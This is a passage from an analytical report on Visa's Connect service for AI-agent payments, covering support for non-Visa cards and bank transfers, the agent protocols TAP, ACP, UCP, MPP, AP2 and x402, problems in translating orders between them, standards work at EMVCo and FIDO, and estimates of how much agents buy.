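American Express often issues the card as well as running the network, so it has more control over how its cards are used than Mastercard does. Connect could support American Express cards, since TMS can get tokens for them. However, Visa's guide lists two restrictions that don't apply to Visa or Mastercard. A reseller or partner must have a direct agreement with American Express to enable these tokens for its merchants. American Express also doesn't support network tokens for payment facilitators, which are companies that let many small merchants take cards through the facilitator's own account.

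This could affect many small shops. A shop that uses a payment facilitator might be able to accept an agent's Visa or Mastercard token but not an American Express one. The facilitator could perhaps send the actual card number instead, if American Express and Connect both allowed it, but the payment would then lose the protection that makes tokens attractive for agents.

So the card fails the test of equal terms, at least for these merchants, although American Express set the conditions and Visa can't waive them. Visa's service can only be as open as the other networks it depends on allow. An American Express payment would still be as independent of Visa's network as a Mastercard payment.

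### A US debit card with two networks

Many American debit cards have one network's brand on the front and can also use a second, less familiar network, such as STAR or NYCE. Suppose the buyer's card has Visa on the front and STAR as the alternative. It is the only card in these examples that offers a real choice of routing. US rules generally let the merchant choose which network to use, and merchants often prefer the cheaper one.

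Connect should be compatible with the card because it is a Visa card. It is unclear whether Connect can also send an agent's payment over STAR. TMS lists "Pinless Debit" as a card type, a term that generally means a debit payment made over a network like STAR without a PIN. But Visa's guide mentions PINless debit for only one of its 25 processing connections, GPN, and the agent guide doesn't mention it.

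If the agent pays with a Visa token, STAR can't read it, so Visa would first have to convert it back into the card number. Visa's terms allow a token to leave the network that issued it only where that network's rules permit this. Merchants would therefore need to know whether Visa does this conversion for agent payments, what it costs, and whether the payment keeps its fraud protection on the other network. If it doesn't, merchants might have good reason not to choose STAR even when they can.

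Whether a payment is independent of Visa depends on how it starts. If Connect sent the card number to STAR, the Visa network would not be involved, but if the payment started with a Visa token, Visa would have to take part even though STAR carried the payment. A merchant that cares about debit costs should also ask who chooses the network, since the agent platform, Connect and the merchant's acquirer could all be able to.

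### A stablecoin balance

A stablecoin is a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. Someone with stablecoins could pay through Connect with a Visa card linked to her balance. Visa said in June 2026 that more than 160 such card programmes were live or in development, and that the cards could be used wherever Visa is accepted. The shop would receive an ordinary Visa payment. Connect would probably treat the card like any other Visa card, so equal terms should be easy to achieve, but the payment would depend entirely on Visa's network.

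Paying the shop directly from a digital wallet wouldn't depend on that network. Visa doesn't promise this in its announcement of Connect, and its public guides for agent payments don't explain how to do it.

Visa also uses stablecoins to settle card payments with its client banks after a purchase. Visa reported that this was running at about $7 billion a year as of March 2026. Such settlement is different from accepting stablecoins from buyers, who may have paid with an ordinary credit card.

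### A bank-to-bank payment

The buyer could also pay directly from her bank account, for example through ACH, the main American system for transfers between banks. Visa already has some of the technology this requires. TMS can store US and Canadian account numbers, and Cybersource advertises support for ACH and electronic checks. In the same June announcement, Visa described Unified Checkout, which accepts card and non-card payments and supports purchases made with AI.

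But Visa hasn't said that Connect uses Unified Checkout, and its April promise was limited to cards. McKee reports that Visa positions Connect as a way to reach multiple "payment types". He doesn't name them, but they could include bank transfers. In the agent guide, a business creating a TMS identifier must supply a card number and may add a bank account number. The later steps enroll a card, tie a passkey to it and retrieve a tokenized card. It is therefore unproven that Connect will let agents pay by bank transfer.

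If Visa did add ACH, independence would be straightforward because the banks' own system would move the money, but equal terms would take more work. An ACH payment has no card network token or cryptogram, and the buyer couldn't use a card network's dispute process if the shoes never arrived. Visa would need other ways to verify the buyer and enforce her spending limit, and the shop would need to know what happens if her bank returns the payment after the shoes have shipped.

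## Accepting purchases made through different agent protocols

The shop's software has to be able to read the agent's order for the running shoes, whichever card pays for them. Connect is meant to accept purchases made through any of the four agent protocols that Visa named in April: its own Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP).

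When an agent makes a purchase, someone has to identify the agent, build the order, prove what the buyer permitted and arrange the payment. Each of the four protocols does only some of these jobs, so they are not simply competing versions of the same thing.

### Trusted Agent Protocol

TAP is mainly a way to identify the agent. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and launched it in October 2025. TAP builds on Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's proposal for letting bots sign their web requests.

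*Securing agentic commerce*, written by Lohe and Allen for Cloudflare, explains how agents' signatures are checked. Visa lists each registered agent's public key in a directory, so that others can check what the agent signs with its secret key. The signature covers the shop's domain, the page requested, the signature's start and expiry times, a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is a value the agent never uses twice.

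Cloudflare then runs seven checks on the shop's behalf. It confirms that there is a signature, finds the public key, checks the time, makes sure it hasn't seen the nonce recently, reads the tag, rebuilds the text the agent should have signed, and verifies the signature against that text. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for an hour. A criminal who copied the request couldn't use it at another shop, because the domain would be wrong, or repeat it at the same shop, because the nonce would already have been used.

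The agent can also send details about the buyer. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists email addresses, phone numbers, loyalty numbers and a reference that identifies a card account without revealing the card number. A shop could use these to find the buyer's existing account and fill in her details.

Visa also says that the signature lets a merchant verify that the agent has the user's permission to act, which somewhat overstates what the signature proves. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third party's technical note, the agent signs the details about the buyer and the payment with the same key it uses for its requests. The merchant therefore gets the agent's account of what the buyer wants, without the buyer's signature. If an approved agent misunderstood the buyer, its signature would still be valid, so the purchase instruction that Visa stores is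 better evidence of what the buyer wanted.

TAP doesn't build an order either. Once the shop has recognized the agent, it still needs a way to take the agent's order, even if only by letting the agent fill in the usual checkout form.

### Agentic Commerce Protocol

ACP serves the same purpose as that form. It lets a shop sell inside someone else's AI assistant while keeping control of prices, stock and orders. McKee attributes it to OpenAI, but OpenAI and Stripe published it together. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now also credits Meta as a creator. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) dates the first release to 29 September 2025. The latest version Stripe lists is from 17 April 2026, nine days after Visa announced Connect, so Visa's claim of support can't originally have referred to that version.

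An order goes through a "checkout session", a record of the purchase that the shop keeps and the agent can change:

1. The agent asks the shop to create a session for the shoes.
2. The shop returns the current state of the order, such as the price, the delivery options and the payment provider it uses.
3. The agent updates the session when the buyer gives her address or chooses a delivery option, and the shop recalculates the total.
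4. When she confirms, the agent completes the session by sending a payment token, and the shop accepts or declines the order.
5. The shop later sends messages about shipping, delivery and any refund.

*Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a guide for merchants from the payment processor Worldline, stresses that the final decision stays on the merchant's servers, even though the buyer sees the checkout in the agent's interface.

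The payment token comes from a part of ACP called "delegate payment". The agent platform gives the card details to the shop's payment provider, which returns a token for the shop to charge. An allowance limits the token to one purchase from one merchant, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. An agent can't reuse a token for $120 shoes to buy a second pair. But the platform sets the allowance, so the shop again has no signature from the buyer.

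### Universal Commerce Protocol

UCP and ACP do much the same job and are the closest rivals on Visa's list. Google developed UCP with retail partners, and Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* names Wayfair, Target and Etsy among the companies involved. The UCP site lists three stable versions, dated 11 January, 23 January and 8 April 2026, the last being the day Visa announced Connect.

The main difference from ACP is how the shop and the agent platform find out what they both support. The shop publishes a profile at a standard address on its website, listing the features it supports, such as checkout and discounts. The agent platform has a profile too. According to the specification's first version, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), the shop's server picks the protocol version and features from those both sides support. In Google's demonstration, *Under the Hood*, an agent discovers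 what a sample shop can do, starts a checkout and then applies a discount.

The shop's profile also lists "payment handlers", which are sets of rules for collecting a particular kind of payment, such as Google Pay or Shopify's Shop Pay. A handler can restrict the card brands it takes. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Payment Handler Guide* gives the example of a shop that accepts only Visa and Mastercard. So a shop can be compatible with UCP and still turn away an agent with an American Express card. If Visa sets up these profiles for its merchants, outsiders could test Connect by checking the card brands in them, which would give some indication of which networks it supports.

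The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) limits unattended shopping. Its *Checkout Capability* requires the user to complete the checkout herself on a trusted screen, unless the platform and shop support an extension based on the Agent Payments Protocol, a separate Google protocol.

### Machine Payments Protocol

MPP arranges payment for things that software buys from other software, such as a database query or an hour of computing. These purchases may not involve a checkout page. Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company, published MPP on 18 March 2026. It uses the error code 402 "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but, according to API Evangelist, left undefined.

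A purchase takes four messages. The agent requests the data, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent then repeats the request with a payment credential attached. If the payment succeeds, the server sends the data and a receipt. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the core of the protocol. It is a September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Three of the five authors work for Tempo and two for Stripe.

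The core of the Machine Payments Protocol works with any payment method, and a separate document defines each method. The protocol's *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins, cards and Lightning (a system for fast bitcoin payments) as already in production.

On the day MPP came out, Visa (2026) published the card specification for it and a software kit for developers, and said it was enabling MPP on the Visa Acceptance Platform. To pay by card, the agent's side obtains a single-use encrypted network token and sends it as the credential. The buyer and the seller can use different payment companies, according to the Machine Payments Protocol's *Card* page. Pkg Stats' *mpp-card*, a copy of the software's description, says sellers can use the software to accept Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards, so at least on paper Visa's specification isn't limited to Visa's network.

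The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) has another route for cards, in which the seller uses Stripe's own tokens and Stripe processes the payment. MPP's *Accept card payments* guide requires the seller to have a Stripe account for this. Support for "MPP cards" can therefore mean support for either route, and Visa's specification does not cover the Stripe route.

MPP would be awkward for buying shoes because it only presents a price and collects the money. The agent would have to settle the size, color and delivery address with the shop separately.

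### The two protocols missing from Visa's list

None of the four gives the shop the buyer's own signed permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created, is meant to provide it. Once the agent knows what to buy, it assembles a Checkout Mandate covering the order and a Payment Mandate covering the payment. The user signs both on a "trusted surface", which is in effect a screen that the agent doesn't control, and the agent can then present them as proof. The AP2 specification requires ordinary, predictable software to check the mandates, even if an AI agent handles the rest of the transaction, so a clever argument shouldn't be able to get a bad mandate accepted.

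In April 2026, Google added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale.

The other protocol, x402, competes with MPP. The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* attributes it to Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. x402 uses the same 402 code as MPP and a similar exchange of messages, but it usually settles payments on a blockchain.

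The table shows which jobs each of the six protocols does.

| Protocol | Identifies the agent | Builds the order | Proves the buyer's permission | Arranges payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | No | Only by the agent's word | Can pass payment details |
| ACP | Not its main job | Yes | Limits on the token, set by the platform | Passes a token to the shop |
| UCP | Not its main job | Yes | Only with AP2 | Through payment handlers |
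| MPP | No | Price only | No | Yes |
| AP2 | No | No | Yes | Authorizes it |
| x402 | No | Price only | No | Yes |

A shop could use TAP to recognize an agent, UCP to take its order and AP2 to check the buyer's permission, all in a single sale. The main competition is between ACP and UCP, and between MPP and x402, but some companies support competing protocols. Stripe, which helped create ACP, also has software for taking card and Apple Pay payments in UCP checkouts.

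### Whether Connect supports AP2 and x402

As of early December 2026, Visa has not publicly confirmed that Connect supports either protocol. The April announcement uses "including" before its list, so the list may not be complete, but McKee listed the same four in June.

Visa has shown interest in x402. When Visa launched TAP, it planned to align it with both x402 and ACP, and it later described its MPP card specification as a complement to x402. In January, Nevermined (2026), a company outside Visa, published a draft extension that settles x402 payments with Visa cards through Visa Intelligent Commerce. The extension makes x402 support in Connect technically plausible, but it is at version 0.1 and isn't part of Connect.

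AP2 matters more for shops, because the usefulness of Visa's support for UCP depends on it. Without AP2, Connect could handle a UCP order only after the buyer had completed the checkout herself, which might be fine for shoes but would be useless for the concert tickets.

Some names in Visa's software could be mistaken for evidence that it uses other agent protocols. The `acp` in Visa's web addresses for agent payments, such as `/acp/v1/instructions`, more likely stands for "Agentic Commerce Platform" than for the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Cybersource called its guide to the requests sent to these addresses the "Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide". The requests also enroll cards and register purchase instructions, whereas the protocol creates checkout sessions. The `mandates` field in Visa's requests contains Visa's purchase instruction, not AP2's signed mandates.

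### Translating an order for $120 shoes

McKee describes Connect as a "translation and orchestration layer", so a merchant shouldn't need to understand each protocol. Visa hasn't published how the translation works. The example below illustrates what any translator would have to do. Its last column is based on the fields in Visa's pilot guide.

Suppose a shop receives two orders for the same $120 shoes, one from an assistant that uses ACP and the other from an assistant that uses UCP with AP2.

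| Information | ACP order | UCP order with AP2 | Common payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 12000 cents | 12000 cents | 120.00 |
| Shop | The merchant named in the token's allowance | The shop's profile | Merchant name, country and web address |
| Card | Token from the shop's payment provider | Whatever the payment handler collects | Network token and cryptogram |
| Size and color | Item in the checkout session | Item in the checkout | Free-text description |
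| Delivery address | In the checkout session | In the checkout | Not needed for payment, so it goes to the shop's order system |
| One-use limit | In the token's allowance | Depends on the payment handler | No matching field |
| Buyer's signed permission | None | AP2 mandates | No matching field |

The price is easy to translate but also easy to get wrong. UCP states amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so $120 is written as 12000, while Visa's samples use decimals. If the translator passed on 12000 without converting it, the shop would charge $12,000. Dividing every amount by 100 would also cause errors, because the Japanese yen has no smaller unit and 12000 means ¥12,000.

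Dates and currencies need similar care. Dates in UCP are readable text, but the expiry time in one of Visa's samples is `1784841600`, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 21:20 UTC on 23 July 2026. Currency formats vary even within Visa's own guide, where the sample purchase instruction uses the letters `USD` and a sample passkey request uses `978`, the numeric code for the euro. These are routine problems for payment software, and Visa has decades of practice with them.

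The card is harder to handle, because changing a token's format doesn't make it usable. If Stripe issued the token in the ACP order, Connect would need Stripe's cooperation to use it, just as it would for cards in Stripe's vault. The shop could avoid this by naming Visa as its payment provider in the checkout session, so that the assistant gets its token from Visa. That works only if the company that runs the assistant is willing to send card details to Visa.

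### Permissions and limits that don't translate

The pilot guide's purchase instruction has fields for the maximum price, the expiry time, the quantity of goods and how often a payment recurs, but none for how many times the agent may use the permission. Connect could still enforce a one-use limit by releasing only one cryptogram, but Visa would have to build that rule into its software.

The difference would matter if, for example, the assistant lost its connection just after paying and, having received no confirmation, sent the order again. With ACP's one-use token, the second payment would fail. If the translator treated the repeated order as new and fetched a new cryptogram, the buyer could be charged $240 for two pairs of shoes. A well-built translator would recognize the repeat, but the buyer's protection would then depend on Visa's software instead of the token.

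Signed permissions are even harder to translate, because a digital signature matches only the exact text that the buyer signed. If Connect rewrote an AP2 mandate in its own format, the signature would no longer match. Connect could verify the original and tell the shop that it was valid, but the shop would then have to trust Visa's check. Alternatively, Connect could pass on the original unchanged. That would preserve the evidence for a later dispute, but the shop or the issuer would need software that can read AP2, which Connect was meant to make unnecessary. Visa's requests have optional fields for evidence of how a user proved her identity, and these might be able to hold a mandate, but Visa's sample fills them with data from its own passkey.

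TAP signatures have a similar limit. They cover the shop's domain and the page, so if Connect received a request and forwarded it to a different address, the shop couldn't check the signature against that address. Connect or the shop's website has to check the signature when the request arrives.

Translating an order between protocols also can't add evidence the order lacks. If an unregistered agent sends a UCP order without AP2, the order contains no proof of the agent's identity and no signature from the buyer. Connect could ask the buyer to verify herself with a Visa passkey before it continued. That would add protection, but also a Visa step in a purchase that was supposed to work through UCP.

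The shop's replies also have to be translated into the assistant's protocol, for example when size 10.5 is out of stock or delivery adds $8. Visa isn't the only payment company offering this kind of service. The Dutch payment processor Adyen already documents one for UCP. An agent platform asks Adyen to create a checkout session. Adyen checks the stock and works out tax and shipping with the merchant, then returns the result in UCP's format.

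### How open Connect is to outside protocols

Connect is probably compatible with the protocols Visa names. ACP, UCP and MPP are all open, so Visa doesn't need their creators' permission to read them. The evidence is strongest for MPP, because Visa wrote its card specification and published the software. For ACP and UCP, the evidence is Visa's announcement and McKee's report, which Visa licensed. Visa hasn't said which versions Connect supports, so a shop that needs a recent feature would need to ask Visa.

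Whether Visa treats the protocols equally is less certain, mainly because of TAP. Visa requires TAP on the direct route, according to its *Getting Started* guide, and may apply the same rule to Connect when an agent pays with a Visa card. An agent that used UCP for its orders would then need TAP as well, a requirement that an agent using TAP alone would already meet.

This wouldn't be unreasonable, since TAP and UCP do different jobs and Visa has to identify agents somehow. But it would make the outside protocol dependent on Visa's, and Visa would decide through its registry which agents could use it. The effect on agent platforms might be fairly small, because TAP and Mastercard's system use the same signing method. An agent that can sign requests for one network can reuse much of that work for the other, though it has to register with both because Visa and Mastercard keep separate directories.

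The rule would be harder to justify for a non-Visa card. If the buyer pays with a Mastercard and Mastercard has already approved the agent, a second approval from Visa adds little. Visa hasn't said whether Connect accepts Mastercard's approval in that case, which would be a good test of how open Visa is.

### The work of standards bodies

Several standards bodies are trying to reduce the number of separate systems. EMVCo, which the major card networks jointly own, is the closest to card payments. It manages the technical standards for chip cards and network tokens. EMVCo (2025) announced in November that it was working on agent payments. In June 2026, McKee still found it "largely absent" from public initiatives, but that description is now out of date.

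On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework and invited comments until the end of the month. Its main proposal is "Intent Services", shared records of what a buyer has allowed. Payment companies could use them to register, look up and update this permission before, during and after a purchase.

A signed mandate alone can't enforce a budget across several shops. Suppose a buyer gives her agent a budget of $150 for December. The agent spends $120 on shoes at one shop and then tries to buy a $40 jacket at another. Both shops can see a genuine permission for $150, and each price is below that limit, but the total is $160. To stop the second purchase, someone has to keep a running total that both shops or their payment companies can check. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* makes the related point that a valid card credential shows an issuer that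 the agent can pay, but not that it should make this particular purchase.

EMVCo may also develop a common way to identify agents and a marker that shows everyone in the payment chain that an agent was involved. These would help with the uneven information that issuers may get when an agent pays with a non-Visa card. But merchants can't build any of this yet. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that the framework is far from a final set of rules, and EMVCo calls it a basis for "potential" specifications.

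The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on how users delegate authority to agents. Google contributed AP2 to the alliance in April 2026. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a system it developed with Google to record what a user authorized and to work with AP2. The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning both into payment specifications. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works more generally on how agents prove their identity and authority.

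The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation that its members will evaluate and develop further. The donation therefore doesn't make AP2 a FIDO standard, and the result may differ from the AP2 that developers use today. EMVCo says it is working with FIDO, the World Wide Web Consortium and others, and it presents Intent Services as an addition to systems like Verifiable Intent.

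MPP is at an early stage with the IETF. It is intended to become an internet standard, but it is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the September draft expires on 13 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. TAP, by contrast, uses a method for signing web requests that the IETF has already published as a standard.

### What happens to Connect if one standard wins

One weakness of Connect, according to McKee, is that merchants may have less need for a layer that hides the differences between protocols if the market quickly settles on a dominant standard. He also warns that EMVCo or a regulator could eventually require open standards, which would make Connect less distinctive.

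There are some signs of movement in that direction. Visa and Mastercard base their systems for identifying agents on the same proposal from Cloudflare, and American Express plans to do so too. UCP uses AP2 for permissions instead of its own system, and representatives of Visa and Mastercard are leading FIDO's development of AP2. Stripe supports both UCP and ACP, so it may not matter much to a merchant which of the two wins.

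But most of this agreement is within one job, and the others remain unsettled. If ACP disappeared and every shop used UCP, shops would still need to recognize agents, check permissions and accept several kinds of payment. Connect would still offer tokens, product catalogs and access to several card networks, but it would lose one selling point, probably the one easiest to explain to merchants.

The protocols also keep changing. UCP had three stable versions in its first three months and is expanding into hotels and food. Each new payment method for MPP needs its own specification. Although Mastercard has an interest in encouraging merchants, its *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* warns that the field "remains dynamic and subject to change" and advises them to get simpler forms of agent shopping working first. Even if one protocol won, shops and agents would still use different versions of it, and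 someone would have to handle the mismatch.

Constant change is also a drawback for Connect's customers, because they can use a new feature only after Visa has added it. A shop with its own UCP connection could adopt a new discount feature as soon as its developers were ready, without waiting for Visa. Connect might also support only the features that several protocols have in common. Large retailers with their own developers may find these limits too restrictive, while a small shop would probably accept the delay to avoid maintaining the connections itself.

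A single standard doesn't look like much of a threat to Connect for the next year or so, because EMVCo hasn't started writing detailed specifications and FIDO is still developing its version of AP2. Visa also has some protection in the longer run. It part-owns EMVCo and helps lead FIDO's payments group, so it is unlikely to be surprised by a standard from either and could build support into Connect while the standard was still being written. A more immediate danger is that merchants' existing payment companies start handling several protocols themselves, as Stripe has begun to do. Connect's translation could then lose much of its value even if the protocols never converge.

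## How much AI agents buy so far

Estimates of AI's share of online sales differ by a factor of a hundred. Salesforce, a business software company, estimated that AI and agents influenced about 20% of the world's online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion, according to the State of AI Report. Mastercard cites an estimate that agents "mediate" 0.2% of online sales. The figures cover different periods, but most of the gap is probably because they count different kinds of sales.

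Reports on agentic commerce tend to mix three activities. With AI advice, the buyer asks an assistant which running shoes to get, then pays on the shop's website. With in-chat checkout, she confirms the order and pays without leaving the assistant. With an unattended payment, the agent buys the shoes under a permission she gave earlier, without asking her to confirm the purchase.

Connect could earn from in-chat checkout and unattended payments, because both require someone to turn the agent's order into a card payment. When an AI only gives advice, Connect has no payment to handle. Visa might still charge merchants for making their catalogs readable to assistants. Its network also collects its usual fee if the buyer pays the shop with a Visa card, but it would collect that fee without Connect.

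### AI advice

Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which draws on surveys in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, reports that 30% of consumers research products with ChatGPT before buying.

Website records give a much smaller number. In the last quarter of 2025, links from AI services produced 0.2% of visits in a global benchmark by the analytics company Contentsquare, according to Ecommerce Guide's *AI ecommerce statistics 2026* (2026). Both numbers can be right, because surveys count someone as a user even if she uses ChatGPT for only one purchase in twenty. If she then types the shop's address into her browser, the shop's records won't show that AI was involved.

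In January 2025, Adobe found that visitors who came to US retail sites from AI services were 49% less likely to buy than other visitors, but by September 2026 they were 90% more likely. Some of them had presumably decided to buy before they clicked.

"We are seeing adoption for shopping, but not yet for autonomous payments," McInerney told an investor conference in September 2026, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*. He said that consumers were comparing products with AI and then paying on sellers' websites.

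### Checkout inside AI services

The best-known trial of in-chat checkout was OpenAI's Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 and scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few shoppers completed a purchase, according to Mastercard's *Encoding trust*. OpenAI decided on 24 March to send ChatGPT purchases to merchants, according to Everything PR News' *Agentic Commerce* (2026).

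Walmart shoppers were about a third as likely to buy through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. State of AI's *Agentic Commerce Has Shipped* attributes this comparison to Lily Varon, an analyst at the research firm Forrester.

This is one retailer's experience with one early product, and it may not have been a fair test, since keener shoppers may have been more likely to click through. But it fits Adobe's finding. Assistants seem good at sending buyers to shops but, so far, worse at completing sales themselves. That pattern is bad for Connect, which has no payment to handle when the buyer leaves the assistant to pay.

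Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol and was its most prominent use. The protocol lost that use two weeks before Visa named it as one of four protocols in April.

Other companies have kept trying. As of 2 November 2026, Google's Gemini and AI Mode, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity all offered checkout in the chat, according to Everything PR News, and Walmart had opened an invitation-only gateway to outside agents. When the State of AI Report reviewed the evidence, no major retailer had published separate figures for sales that an agent completes from start to finish, so outsiders couldn't tell whether these services were selling more than ChatGPT had.

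### Payments that nobody confirms

Few consumers say they want an agent to spend their money unattended. Mastercard cites an Accenture survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which 9% were open to an agent buying things independently within limits they had set. *Two-Thirds of Consumers Are Ready to Try Agentic Shopping* (Commerce and PayPal, 2026) reports much wider interest, but many of its respondents wanted to approve a purchase before the AI could make it, which is closer to in-chat checkout than to independent buying.

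In May 2026, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,065 American adults for Visa, with more encouraging results. Visa (2026) reports that 72% had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% would trust Visa to handle payments made by agents. Harris asked roughly 1,030 people about each brand, so the margin of error is about three percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

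The survey result may still depend heavily on the questions asked. People who trust Visa with an agent's payment may be thinking of the fraud protection on their cards, and they could still dislike software deciding when to spend. The survey also measured trust rather than use, and many people who trust Visa have never let an agent buy anything.

Unattended payment may catch on sooner among businesses. On 20 October 2026, Visa announced a pilot with BILL, which helps companies pay their bills, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect what customers owe them. According to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), a business customer gives BILL's agent tokenized payment details and clear instructions on what to pay and how. The agent then starts the payment, and Billtrust uses Visa's technology to let it go through without anyone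 at the business having to authenticate it.

Paying an invoice is much easier for an agent than shopping, because the agent doesn't need to know the buyer's tastes. The invoice states the supplier and the amount, it often resembles last month's, and software can check it against a purchase order or contract. The payer may also have a financial motive. FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use* describes earlier Visa pilots in which automated bill payments let businesses earn cashback by paying with a card. Suppliers may be less enthusiastic, since they generally bear the cost of accepting cards.

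Visa hasn't given the number or value of payments in the BILL and Billtrust pilot, or said whether the pilot uses Connect. McKee sees payments made directly from invoices and contracts as an opportunity for Connect. If these payments grow, they could make statistics on agentic commerce harder to interpret, because an agent that pays an invoice is paying for something a person at the business had already decided to buy.

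### Visa's own counts

Visa's most recent figure is its October count of nearly 50 AI partners in production. The count shows that companies are willing to connect to Visa's services, but not how much their agents buy, since one partner might handle a million purchases and another ten.

On Visa's earnings call that month, McInerney said that agentic commerce would remain "very small" beside Visa's whole business over the next four quarters, and that consumer use was still at an early stage. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports these remarks and adds that Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to gain real commercial traction. McInerney's caution is fairly strong evidence that agents still buy little, because he has good reason to make the business sound large.

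Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, 9% more than the year before, but didn't say how many came from agents. In December 2025, Visa (2025) announced that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of transactions initiated by agents, which is the clearest count it has given. Visa averaged about 8,900 transactions a second over the year, so even 999 agent purchases would equal only roughly a tenth of a second of its usual volume. The count has surely grown, but Visa hasn't published an update.

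Visa hasn't disclosed how many purchases have gone through Connect, what they were worth, how many merchants use it or how many purchases involved a non-Visa card. In June, McKee gave no volumes and listed measurable demand from merchants among the things Connect still had to prove. Connect may have processed anywhere from a few dozen purchases to a few million, but the lower end is more likely because it is a pilot.

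### Mastercard's estimate of 0.4%

The most specific estimate for the whole market is that agents account for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by volume and 0.2% by value. Hobart-Williams writes that Mastercard cited research with these figures in July 2026. The same figures appear in *Encoding trust*, which Mastercard dates May 2026. Its source note credits "Agentic Commerce Adoption Benchmarks 2026" by a firm called Presenc AI.

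If the percentages are right, agents make 0.4% of online purchases and account for 0.2% of the money spent, so their average purchase is worth half the overall average.

Rounding makes this estimate imprecise. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and 0.4% anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, so the average agent purchase could be worth anywhere from a third to about 70% of the overall average. It would be smaller in any case, as one would expect if people try agents on cheap things first. But many tiny purchases by software, such as paying a cent for a database query, would also lower the average, regardless of how people shop.

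The bigger problem is that Mastercard calls the purchases "agent-mediated" without defining the term or explaining how Presenc AI measured them. The term could mean that an agent paid, or only that an assistant helped someone choose.

Ordinary shoppers who clicked a link in a chat could account for all of Mastercard's 0.4%, even if no agent had paid for anything. Contentsquare traced 0.2% of visits to AI services, and Adobe found that such visitors were 90% more likely to buy. Together, these figures would put their share of purchases at roughly 0.38%. The match with Mastercard's figure may well be a coincidence, because Contentsquare's benchmark is global and from late 2025, while Adobe's figure is for American retail sites in September 2026.

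That would fit Mastercard's description of the market, in which agents mostly help find, compare and recommend products and a person still approves the payment. It therefore seems safest to treat 0.4% as a generous upper estimate of the share of online purchases that agents currently pay for. The share that Connect could handle is probably much smaller.

### What merchants and forecasters expect

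Merchants expect much more. McKee reports that 68% of merchants surveyed by 451 Research in 2026 believed AI agents could initiate at least 10% of their e-commerce transactions within three years. He doesn't give the number of merchants or the wording of the question.

The 68% is a share of merchants, not of sales, and is based on what they think could happen. Measuring agents' share of orders would require dividing the number they placed by all orders over the same period. Going from 0.4% to 10% in three years would mean growing 25-fold, or nearly tripling every year. Merchants' beliefs are weak evidence that this will happen, though new technologies do sometimes grow that fast.

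Most merchants lack a reliable baseline for predicting how much agents will buy. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* found that only 27% of large merchants and 19% of small and medium-sized ones could clearly identify purchases driven by agents. Agents' signatures would help merchants identify these purchases, as would the marker for agent payments that EMVCo is considering.

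Similar caution applies to HFS Research's *With 71% targeting agent-readiness, build your engine before the storefront*, a study of retail, consumer goods and travel companies. It found that 59% got less than 5% of their direct consumer revenue through agents, and possibly none. The same share expected to get at least 15% within two years. Some companies may also be preparing for agents because they fear missing out. In PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce*, 86% of large enterprises agreed that delaying adoption risked losing customers, which is a good reason to prepare even if agents aren't buying much yet.

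Forecasts for 2030 run from hundreds of billions of dollars to many trillions:

| Forecaster | Amount by 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $190 billion to $385 billion | US online spending |
| Juniper Research | $1.5 trillion | Agentic commerce worldwide |
| McKinsey | $3 trillion to $5 trillion | Consumer spending worldwide |
| Deloitte | $17.5 trillion | About $15 trillion between businesses and $2.5 trillion by consumers |

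Activant Capital, an investment firm, presents the Morgan Stanley and McKinsey figures together, and PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Advances Agentic AI Commerce in India* gives Deloitte's. Much of the difference between the figures comes from what each one covers. Deloitte's total is more than three times the top of McKinsey's range, but its figure for consumers alone is slightly below the bottom of that range.

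Juniper Research's *Agentic Commerce Set to Generate $1.5 Trillion Globally by 2030* (2026) describes 2025 and 2026 as years of "only pilot deployments", and TechNode Global reports that the firm's estimate for 2026 is $8 billion. Spending would have to almost quadruple every year for four years to reach $1.5 trillion by 2030. Even with that growth, Juniper doesn't expect agents to replace ordinary online checkouts for the foreseeable future.

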